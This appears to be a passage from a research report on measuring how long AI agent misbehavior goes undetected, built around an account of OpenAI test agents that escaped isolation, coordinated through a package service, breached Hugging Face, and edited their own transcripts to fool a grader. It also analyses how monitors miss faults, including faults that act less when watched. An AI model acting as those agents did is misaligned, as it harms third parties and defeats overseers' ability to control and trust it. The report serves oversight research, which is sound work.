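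The dormant interval can be short. The model behind Calculator Hacking misused its web tool in ordinary traffic, so for many users the dormant interval was probably close to zero and the misbehavior was active for nearly all of the dwell time.

### Whether a dormant fault should count

Someone might object that a tendency which has never shown itself isn't misbehavior, and that the clock should start at the first act. The objection is strongest for misalignment, because almost any model would probably do something wrong under some condition. If that were enough to start the clock, every agent's dwell time would begin when it was deployed. The first act is also easier to identify in a log than the point when a tendency began. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026), a test of monitoring software, measures delay from the first harmful step. Its reviewers agreed fairly well on which step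 that was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement).

However, inspection can find a dormant fault before the agent acts on it. An administrator can read a list of saved memories, and a programmer who read version 1.0.16 of the Postmark tool before installing it could have spotted the extra line. Pulipaka and colleagues detected attempts to plant a fault from a model's internal activity. Their classifiers distinguished poisoned documents from harmless ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

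Suppose an audit finds the Harbor Clearing rule on day 20. A clock that starts at the first act would record no detection time, because the agent never acted on the rule. The company's statistics would omit its best result, and its inspections would appear to have achieved nothing.

This reply works better for memories and tools than for faults in the model's weights. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can depend on the surrounding documents, tools and permissions, and these combine in so many ways that exhaustive testing is very difficult. If no available method could have found a backdoor, a long dormant interval is weak evidence about the owner's diligence, though it still shows how long the risk existed.

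The best solution is to report both intervals and say which event started the dormant one. An agent that is dormant for 40 days and active for 7 has the same dwell time as one that is dormant for 7 days and active for 40, but the second agent misdirects payments for almost six weeks. If an audit finds the fault on day 20, before the agent has acted on it, the record should show 20 dormant days and no active interval. If the date of the first act is uncertain, the record can give the earliest and latest possible dates.

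Summaries of many cases should also include the total dwell time, because its median can differ from the sum of the median dormant and active intervals. For example, three cases might have dormant intervals of 40, 1 and 30 days and active intervals of 7, 60 and 2 days. The medians are 30 and 7 days, which sum to 37, but the median dwell time is 47 days.

### Counting exposure as well as days

Calendar days can mislead because the same agent may run in thousands of copies. An active interval of seven days means much more opportunity for harm in 1,000 copies than in one. Three units of exposure capture the difference:

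- An action is one step that affects something outside the model, such as sending an email or changing a file.
- A run is one task from start to finish.
- An instance-day is one copy of the agent in service for one day.

If 1,000 copies run with a fault for 7 days, the exposure is 7,000 instance-days. At 50 tasks per copy per day, the copies would complete 350,000 tasks, and a fault that appears in one task out of 10,000 would appear about 35 times. A single copy would complete only 350 tasks in the same week, and the fault would have about a 3% chance of appearing. If the copies acquire the fault at different times, each copy's days have to be counted separately and then added. For example, 600 copies with the fault for 7 days and 400 with it for 2 days make 5,000 instance-days.

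Instance-days are less useful for agents that exist only briefly. A thousand copies that each run for ten minutes add up to about 7 instance-days, even though they may send thousands of emails. Runs or actions are a better measure for these agents. Felicia and colleagues likewise count delay in steps, which makes sense when an agent can do all its damage within one task.

Reports should give both exposure and elapsed time, because some delays don't depend on how many copies are running. An analyst who needs a day to examine a suspicious log needs that day whether there is one copy or 1,000. The 1,000 copies also aren't 1,000 independent cases. Matsuoka warns that copies that share a fault can fail together, and one discovery may reveal the fault in all of them. If the fault is in the shared model, the 7,000 instance-days are the exposure from a single case with an active interval of 7 days.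 If each user has a separate memory, a poisoned memory entry may affect just one copy, so a week of exposure is only 7 instance-days.

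## When the clock stops for an AI agent

In the Harbor Clearing example, the clock stopped on day 47, when a bookkeeper noticed that a reimbursement had gone to the wrong company. It could also have stopped earlier or later. Suppose the assistant's log recorded the wrong name on day 40, as soon as it appeared in the summary. The payment software flagged an unfamiliar recipient on day 43, but nobody read the flag. The bookkeeper at first blamed a colleague's typing. An IT worker found the rule in the assistant's memory on day 50 and deleted it on day 51, along with a copy the assistant had made.

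| End point | Day | Days since the first harmful act | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record exists | 40 | 0 | Nobody looks at it |
| An alert fires | 43 | 3 | The alert waits in a queue |
| A person recognizes misbehavior | 47 | 7 | The blame falls on somebody else |
| Someone traces it to the agent and its operator | 50 | 10 | The agent keeps working |
| The agent can do no further harm | 51 | 11 | Nothing, if no other copy survives |

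Dwell time ends when someone recognizes the misbehavior. The time taken to trace the agent to its operator should be recorded separately, because tracing matters more for agents than for intruders. A company can usually remove an intruder without learning who it was, but the people who see the damage from an agent may work for a different company from the one that runs it. Until they find the operator, it may not know that it should switch the agent off.

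### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the break-in, so we can date most of these end points for a real case.

The agents were under internal evaluation, not working for customers. OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and on an internal research model that was never meant for release and drove most of the activity. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cautions that such a test measures the upper limit of what a model can do, not its normal behavior in production.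 But the agents' actions reached another company's live systems, and OpenAI's staff had to notice them much as the owner of any deployed agent would.

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behavior to training runs in the spring. On May 12, an agent used Artifactory, a service OpenAI provided so that agents could download software packages, to leave a note asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and replied, turning the service into a message board, although OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work in isolation. On May 26, agents first used the service to gain indirect access to the internet.

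Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made the package service fail. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. Evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again.

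The agents obtained the first secret credentials from Hugging Face's production servers on July 11 and copied private source code in the early hours of July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI began investigating after a July 19 alert about unusual account activity on its own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already revoked credentials from the same set because the attacker had used them, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

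METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check on the agents' side of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR says that board started on the evening of July 8 and mentions a smaller one set up about five hours earlier. These times are consistent with OpenAI's report that the first message after the rebuild was sent at 16:01 UTC.

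METR has much less evidence about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI's investigation process was outside the agreed scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The dates of the alerts and of when OpenAI recognized the problem therefore come mainly from OpenAI.

### Eight end points and four onsets

The table gives the number of calendar days from each possible onset to each possible end point. A dash means the end point came before the onset.

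| End point | Date | From first message (May 12) | From first indirect internet access (May 26) | From renewed internet access (July 8) | From first secrets taken from Hugging Face (July 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees messages and forbidden internet use | About May 26 | 14 | 0 | – | – |
| First alert, which staff trace to an evaluation | June 27 | 46 | 32 | – | – |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after the July 4 outage | July 5 | 54 | 40 | – | – |
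| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | July 16 | 65 | 51 | 8 | 5 |
| Alert that starts OpenAI's investigation | July 19 | 68 | 54 | 11 | 8 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | 69 | 55 | 12 | 9 |
| OpenAI discloses its role | July 21 | 70 | 56 | 13 | 10 |
| OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the model family | July 29 | 78 | 64 | 21 | 18 |

Depending on the end point, one could truthfully say that OpenAI noticed within a day or that it took ten weeks. The table omits the record-based end point because every delay would be zero. The first message was itself stored as a timestamped file, and OpenAI used records of this kind to date most of the later events to the minute.

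The first phase of the incident has two possible detection dates. One is June 27, when responders knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. If that knowledge counts as detection, it came 32 days after the first indirect internet access, and what followed was a failure of response. But someone who sees an act and thinks it tolerable has arguably not recognized it as misbehavior. By that standard, detection came on July 5, after 40 days, and only because the agents had broken the service they were using. An incident record can avoid this dispute by giving both the date staff first saw the activity and the date they judged it to be misbehavior.

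The break-in at Hugging Face is simpler. OpenAI recognized it on July 20, nine days after the agents took the first secrets.

Hugging Face detected its intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, reports that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, July 13, the dwell time was between two and five days. AI software that sorts the company's security telemetry flagged the compromise. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, this change suggests that nobody responded to an alert until staff returned to work.

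The two companies also reached the end points in different orders. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had used them. In June, OpenAI's responders traced the activity to a particular evaluation and then let it continue for another eight days.

A delay of only hours between an alert and containment can also matter. The July 19 alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the evaluation runs at 17:37. In those 5 hours and 34 minutes, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and gained full control of an underlying machine. A log that records only dates would show a delay of zero, because the alert and the response happened on the same day.

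### When an agent counts as contained

OpenAI's repair on July 5 and 6 stopped the agents from doing further harm for about two days at most. It looked like containment because the service was offline, the old credentials no longer worked, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6. But the agents were back on the internet on July 8. Any finding of containment is provisional, because defenders can only confirm it by waiting to see whether the behavior returns.

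The later containment happened in stages. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and reported all work with the model family shut down by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29. Containment therefore took between one and ten days from the alert, depending on which stage counts. July 20 is a reasonable end date if the only concern is this evaluation, but July 29 is safer if training put the fault into the model itself, because any running version could have the same tendency.

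A drop in activity is weak evidence of containment. METR found that a large fraction of two batches of agents stopped early on July 12, for reasons it does not know, and that traffic on the message board fell sharply toward the end of July 13. OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion, though an outside observer might have thought somebody had intervened.

Agents also left traces on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers. They began posting lists of links there on May 24, and a moderator noticed the "spam" and deleted it on June 2, according to a timeline given by Willison. The posts stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but a last burst of edits followed on July 1 and 2. Reuters reports that outside researchers uncovered the agents' role in late August and that OpenAI considers the activity unrelated to Hugging Face. A person therefore noticed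 the posts after nine days, but public attribution to AI agents took about three months. The moderator had no obvious reason to suspect anything but ordinary spam, and deleting it did not stop the agents from posting more.

### Where the accounts differ

Reuters published the first detailed dates in July, before OpenAI published its report. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* retells that account. An agent tried to leave its test environment around July 9, the intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate about the attack until around July 20. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to name them.

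OpenAI's report, published on August 26, matches most of these dates. It dates the renewed internet access to July 8, a day before Reuters' estimate, and the alert to July 19. It also mentions the July 17 contact, but OpenAI was then asking only as a customer, so Reuters was right that the companies had not yet discussed OpenAI's role. None of these differences changes an interval by more than a day or two.

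The start of the clock moved much further. CTech's article puts at least a week between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realization. OpenAI later said its staff had seen warning signs about eight weeks before. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dated the beginning of the attack to July 9, which was reasonable when Hugging Face's records were the main public evidence. But a victim's records begin with the first contact, and most of the earlier events happened on OpenAI's side.

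OpenAI's report contains two possible starting points. The narrative begins on May 8, when an agent in training failed to reach the internet and happened to write a file to the package service. The table of key events at the end lists a file that agents wrote on April 20. Counting from April 20 to OpenAI's recognition on July 20 gives 91 days, 22 more than counting from the first message. But writing a file isn't necessarily misbehavior, and the first message is the earliest clear attempt by agents to communicate with one another.

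Accounts of the July 5 repair differ, and the difference affects when the clock stops. In Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages, which sounds as though staff knew about the message board and removed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that rebuilding the service cleared the board as a side effect, and that the leaders handling the incident were not aware of the board or its significance. If this later account is correct, OpenAI detected a compromised service on July 5 but did not detect agents working together.

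In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as May 13. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, the agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the May 13 event. That report mentions an agent using somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file that day, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence said the probing seemed to go further.

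Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing led to a breach or was part of the July intrusion, so it would be wrong to date the start of the intrusion to May 13 and report a dwell time of 68 days. The probing is better treated as a separate case. A company can finish investigating one act while another by the same agents remains undiscovered. OpenAI had found at least part of the probing by August 26, 105 days after it happened, and Wiedermann-Moeller found the rest after about 17 weeks.

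### Why early signs led to so little

Earlier detection would have helped prevent the July intrusion only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI caught some of the behavior in May and again in June, and the intrusion still happened. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented it by catching the behavior in May, and OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

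Most of what is known about the reasons comes from OpenAI. The leaders of the July outage response didn't know about the board, so the team that saw the messages in late May was apparently not in touch with the people who handled the outage. The June responders knew about the board but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts that decision among the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI has not explained the decision in detail. The agents' assigned task was to break into software, so signs of hacking may have seemed less alarming than usual.

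In July, responders treated the outage as a security problem. They found the flaw, fixed it and reported it to the maker of the package service, as a good security team would after an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise describes an investigation establishing that agents had compromised the service. The repair closed one route but did not address the cause, which was the agents' tendency to keep looking for routes. Evaluations resumed two days later with models that had the same tendency.

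OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident, and says it is now defining which teams must respond and who may stop a run. It had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding agents rather than on research like this. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, each producing too much data for employees to follow in real time.

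Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This fits July 8 to 19, when no published alert reached anyone in time. It fits the earlier phase in June less well, because the monitoring worked then but people misjudged what it had found.

### Would the safeguards on released products have caught it?

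OpenAI says that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behavior. In its tests, its systems for blocking dangerous hacking requests would have marked the models' answers to high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. OpenAI also tested a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on a sample of runs from the incident, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

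The result for the blocking systems is weak evidence about detection. Every ExploitGym task involves attacking software, so a filter that marks such attacks as unsafe would also flag an agent that was doing what OpenAI had asked. It would have stopped the incident by stopping the whole evaluation. The reviewer is more relevant because it judges individual actions. Assessing its usefulness would require knowing its rate of false alarms on ordinary work, since people ignore a reviewer that flags everything.

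OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads the reasoning models write while they work. OpenAI says this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first secrets on July 11, the page would have come by about 04:38 UTC on July 10, at most 53 hours after the agents regained internet access. The alert that actually started the investigation came after eleven and a half days.

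This test used a case whose answer was already known. OpenAI had applied lessons from the investigation to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behavior involved, so it is unsurprising that the improved monitor finds them in the same incident. The monitor could perform much worse on a new kind of misbehavior. An earlier page would have shortened the time to the alert, but on June 27 the time was lost after the alert.

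The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Under those rules, the June responders would have needed to establish that the alert was false to let the run continue, even if the run seemed tolerable.

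### Splitting the interval

A single dwell time hides whether the monitoring or the people were slow. The total time can be split at the alert and at the moment of recognition:

time from onset to containment = (alert − onset) + (recognition − alert) + (containment − recognition)

The table applies this to the two phases of the incident. For the first phase, it uses July 5 as the date of recognition. For the second, it uses the start of the response on July 19, which is the latest time the activity on OpenAI's own systems could have been recognized.

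| Interval | First phase, from May 26 | Second phase, from July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to alert | 32 days | 11 days 12 hours |
| Alert to recognition | 8 days | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Recognition to containment | Less than a day, but it failed on July 8 | 1 to 10 days |

In both phases, most of the time passed before the alert, so better monitoring could have saved the most days. But the eight days in the middle of the first phase were probably the easiest to save, since the responders already had the information they needed.

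Containment latency and forensic coverage, two measures proposed in a paper from the University of Technology Sydney, cover parts of an incident that dwell time leaves out. Like dwell time, containment latency needs a stated starting point. In the first phase, containment on July 5 came eight days after the alert but less than one day after recognition, so a company could appear slow or fast depending on which figure it reported. In the second phase, choosing the alert or recognition as the starting point makes little difference.

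Forensic coverage can be defined as the share of an agent's actions that investigators can reconstruct. It affects the accuracy of every other figure because investigators date the onset from the earliest act they can find. Suppose records preserve each harmful act with probability c, independently of the others. The average number of acts before the first recorded one is then (1 − c)/c, which is about 0.1 at 90% coverage and 4 at 20%. If an agent misbehaves once a week and coverage is 20%, the estimated onset will on average be four weeks too late and the dwell time four weeks too short.

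Gaps in real records are rarely spread so evenly. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days loses all the early acts, and an agent may alter the records itself. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to edit their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the automated grader would read them for signs of cheating. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. METR's data was also missing a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.

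Coverage also depends on whose records investigators can read. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, and its AI tools reconstructed the timeline in hours rather than days, but it could not tell from the log which model was involved. On July 20, it told OpenAI that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. The two companies had to talk to each other to trace the attack, because Hugging Face had a record of the address and OpenAI had the agents.

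## What determines how long detection takes

In both phases of the OpenAI incident, most of the elapsed time came before the first alert. That delay depends on how a fault is discovered. Someone may notice a harmful act, an inspection may find the fault itself, or the agent's behavior may change enough to show up in statistics. A simple model of each route shows what a company would have to measure to predict its own delays.

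### Noticing a harmful act

Suppose a fault acts at random, on average λ times a month, and someone notices each act with probability p, independently of the others. Noticed acts then occur λp times a month, so the average wait for the first one is

mean delay = 1/(λp)

If a fault produces two acts a month and each has a probability p = 0.25 of being noticed, the mean delay from when the fault becomes able to act until someone notices is two months. Noticing takes 1/p, or four, acts on average, so three go unnoticed first. The first act comes an average of half a month after the fault becomes able to act, so the active interval, from the first act to detection, averages a month and a half.

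Detection times vary widely around the mean. In this model, half of such faults are detected within 1.4 months, but 5% go undetected for more than six. One very long case is therefore weak evidence that a company's monitoring has got worse.

When misbehavior is more frequent, it is detected sooner but does just as much harm first. If 1,000 copies of an agent share the fault and each misbehaves twice a month, the mean delay falls to about an hour and a half, but on average three acts still go unnoticed before one is detected. Only a higher p, the probability of detecting each act, reduces that number.

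A rare trigger can make the delay very long. Suppose a planted memory concerns tax, and the user brings up tax once a month. In most of the memory systems in MemoryDojo, agents acted on an available planted entry about 23% of the time. At that rate, the agent would commit a harmful act every 4.3 months, and with p = 0.25 detection would take more than 17 months on average. If the user brings up tax only once a year, detection would take more than 17 years, which is probably longer than the agent will be in service.

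Other triggers switch a fault on permanently. If such a trigger takes a year to occur on average and the fault then acts twice a month, the mean dwell time is 14 months, made up of 12 months before the trigger and 2 months from the trigger to detection. Doubling p from 0.25 to 0.5 would shorten the total by only one month. Reducing the first 12 months requires finding the fault before it acts.

### Finding the fault by inspection

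Suppose a company inspects its agents' memories every Δ days, and each check finds a given fault with probability q. If the fault enters at a random time, the next check comes Δ/2 days later on average. It takes 1/q checks on average to find the fault, so another 1/q − 1 intervals pass after the first check:

mean delay = Δ/2 + Δ(1/q − 1) = Δ(1/q − 1/2)

Monthly checks that each find half of all faults (Δ = 30, q = 0.5) give a mean delay of 45 days. Checking twice as often would reduce the delay to 22.5 days, and making the monthly checks perfect would reduce it to 15. All three are much shorter than the 14 months in the previous example, because an inspection can find a fault before its trigger occurs.

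To measure q, a company has to try its check on known faults. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from plant health. Trained inspectors looked at rhododendron samples, some with a known infection. The ten best of the 16 inspectors recognized 588 of 900 positive cases, or 65%, so an ordinary inspector would do worse. A quick field test detected 39 of 73 positive cases, or 53%.

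The formula also assumes that a fault missed in one check has the same chance of being found in the next. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In that study, a Gemini model judged agents' runs, some of which contained deliberately introduced failures. The model caught 55% of the failures overall, including all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted material in the agent's context.

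If a company's faults were split equally between these two types and it checked monthly, the mean delay would be 15 days for goal drift and 152 days for corrupted material, or about 83 days overall. Applying the formula to the average q of 59% would give a mean of only 36 days, because averaging q hides the slow cases.

Even 152 days may be too optimistic, since the judge might recognize the same 18% of corrupted cases every time and never find the rest. Repeating a check helps when faults escape by chance, as when a reviewer reads a random sample of the logs, but not when a scanner searches for phrases that the planted text doesn't contain. In that situation, a different kind of check is more useful. On the same set of runs, Dubey's statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted material.

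### Detecting a shift in the statistics

Sometimes no single act looks suspicious enough to investigate. Suppose a filter flags 5% of an agent's runs for harmless reasons, and a fault raises this to 6%. Most flagged runs are still harmless, but with enough runs the increase becomes detectable. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The observations follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after that moment while keeping false alarms rare (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*).

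A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score W, which starts at zero. After each observation x, it adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of x after the change, f₁(x), and its probability before the change, f₀(x). If the result is negative, the score returns to zero:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

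In the example, each flagged run adds ln(0.06/0.05) = 0.182 to the score, and each unflagged run subtracts 0.0106. While 5% of runs are flagged, the score tends to fall and stays near zero. At 6%, it rises by about 0.00099 per run on average, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. Without the reset to zero, a long normal period would push the score far below zero, and after a later change it would have to climb back to zero before it could rise toward h.

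A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Xie and colleagues simulate a small shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, beginning at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the shift begins. With a threshold of 1, a false alarm occurs at observation 112.

The average rise of 0.00099 per run is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old behavior, D, which measures how much evidence one run provides. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden, credits him with the first theory of the best achievable delay, published in 1971. Lorden fixed the average number of observations between false alarms, γ, and looked for the method with the shortest delay in the worst case. When γ is very large, the shortest possible delay is approximately

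delay ≈ ln(γ)/D

CUSUM reaches this bound in the limit. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal if the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are both known. But *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption that both are known "extremely oversimplified". For an AI agent, the company may have a good estimate of the old behavior but can only guess at the new one.

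If the company accepts one false alarm per million runs, ln(γ) is 13.8 and the formula gives about 13,900 runs. This is a first-order answer, which becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and here it is much too high. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a version of CUSUM in which evidence arrives continuously:

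mean time between false alarms = (e^h − h − 1)/D

mean delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1)/D

With D = 0.00099, a threshold of 6.9 gives one false alarm per million runs and a delay of about 6,000 runs. The first-order answer corresponds to a threshold of 13.8, which would give about one false alarm per billion runs. The table compares the two calculations for a rise from 5% to 6%.

| Runs between false alarms | First-order delay | Delay from the exact formulas | Days at 100 runs a day |
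|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,300 runs | 1,700 runs | 17 |
| 100,000 | 11,600 runs | 3,700 runs | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,900 runs | 6,000 runs | 60 |

The last column uses the exact formulas. At 100 runs a day, one false alarm per million runs means one every 27 years, and few companies need false alarms to be that rare. A company that accepts one every 100 days can cut the delay from 60 days to 17. A company with 100,000 runs a day would detect the same change within an hour and a half, even at the strictest setting in the table.

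The size of the change affects detection time more than the false-alarm rate does. If the fault raised the share of flagged runs to 10% instead of 6%, the first-order delay would fall from 13,900 runs to about 670. A better filter can save more time than a lower threshold because it widens the gap between normal and faulty flag rates.

### Delays measured on language models

Itkin (2026) applied this theory to the moment when a language model begins to make things up in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. Itkin compared several detectors that read text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The test set had 2,700 texts, and human annotators had marked invented material in 943 of them. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, Lorden's bound is about 1.3 tokens.

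The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm and caught less than a third of the cases. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often came after the passage had ended. The detectors were also allowed frequent false alarms. The texts averaged around 120 tokens, and an accurate one would typically set off about one alarm.

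Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's per-token score, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. Neither recalibrating the score nor adding more input features helped, so detectors of this type may be unable to close much of the gap to the 1.3-token bound.

Dubey applied CUSUM to agent telemetry such as the text of each step, the tools called and the errors returned. In example runs with four kinds of introduced failure, the alarm came one step after the failure began. However, across several sets of runs with real tools, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in a loop and at most 20% of those given the wrong document.

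CUSUM also needs time to accumulate evidence, so it has little to add up when an agent does its damage in two steps. When at least nine steps remained after the failure began, Dubey's monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a method that judged each step separately. With three steps or fewer, its advantage was only 9 points. In a collection of runs from another project, where 61% of the failures ended within three steps, the monitor caught about 5% of all failures.

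Gradual changes are also hard to detect, because each step looks much like the last. Dubey tested monitors that measure how surprising each step is, and none of them detected slow goal drift. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports more success with a measure of how far an agent has moved from its original behavior. In its experiment, the agent's choice of tools shifted over 200 steps toward borderline but permitted ones. The measure detected the shift 126 steps after it began, when the share of borderline tools had risen from 20% to about 55%. A system that enforced fixed rules never flagged it. The experiment used a simple program in place of a real model, so it mainly shows that the calculation works.

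Simple rules can raise an alarm sooner than sequential tests, which combine evidence from several steps. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had a second model score each step of a mathematical solution. A rule that raised an alarm as soon as one score fell below a fixed threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through the solution. Sequential tests caught more wrong answers, but much later.

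This comparison depends partly on which cases are averaged, because Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only for the wrong answers that a monitor caught. A monitor that catches only the easy cases, and catches them early, will appear faster than one that also catches the difficult cases late. The effect can be large, as in Itkin's two averages of 11 to 13 tokens and 56 to 66 tokens.

### Faults that act less when watched

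All three models assume that observation doesn't affect the fault. If it does, the delay can be much longer. Suppose a company reviews a quarter of its agent's runs and recognizes every harmful act in them, so that p = 0.25. With two acts a month spread evenly over all runs, the mean delay is two months, as before. Now suppose the fault causes harmful acts a tenth as often in the reviewed runs. Reviewers would then see 0.05 acts a month instead of 0.5, and the mean delay would be 20 months. The unreviewed runs would contain 1.5 acts a month, or about 30 by the time of detection.

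Inspections that test the agent's behavior have the same weakness. Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that passing a finite assessment cannot rule out a fault that stays inactive during it, so observation has to continue afterwards. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the logarithmic rule for CUSUM can also fail. If the change in behavior shrinks as the alarm rule becomes stricter, the detection delay can grow as fast as the time between false alarms.

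A company can reduce the problem by choosing runs for review at random after they finish, so that the agent cannot tell during a run whether anyone will review it. Reading an agent's stored memories or a tool's code is also less vulnerable, because neither depends on how the agent behaves at the time of the check.

### Baselines that move

A statistical monitor compares new behavior with a baseline, and a model update can change that baseline without causing a fault. If a harmless update raises the share of flagged runs from 5% to 6%, CUSUM will give a false alarm after about 6,000 runs. If an update lowers the share to 4% and a fault then raises it back to 5%, a monitor that still uses the old baseline will register no change.

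The company running the agent may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 online model services over more than four months. The checks revealed 37 probable changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The detection rule ignored small shifts, so there may have been more changes.

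A monitor can perform badly with the wrong baseline. In Dubey's results, a monitor calibrated on one model and used on another scored 0.53 at telling failed runs from healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its score to 0.89.

Recalibration takes time, though. To measure a 5% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a company needs about 47,500 runs, which takes more than a year at 100 runs a day. Recalibration can also hide latent misalignment. If a new model has a misaligned tendency from the start and the company uses its first weeks of behavior as the new baseline, the monitor will treat the misbehavior as normal.

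*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends change detection for deployed models but warns that their outputs aren't independent observations. For example, users adapt their questions to earlier answers, and tools feed results back to the model. If flagged runs come in groups because one customer submits many similar tasks, an ordinary busy day can look like a change, and false alarms will be more frequent than the formulas predict.

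### Faults that spread between agents

Another assumption in the models is that a fault does not spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating can spread this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test.

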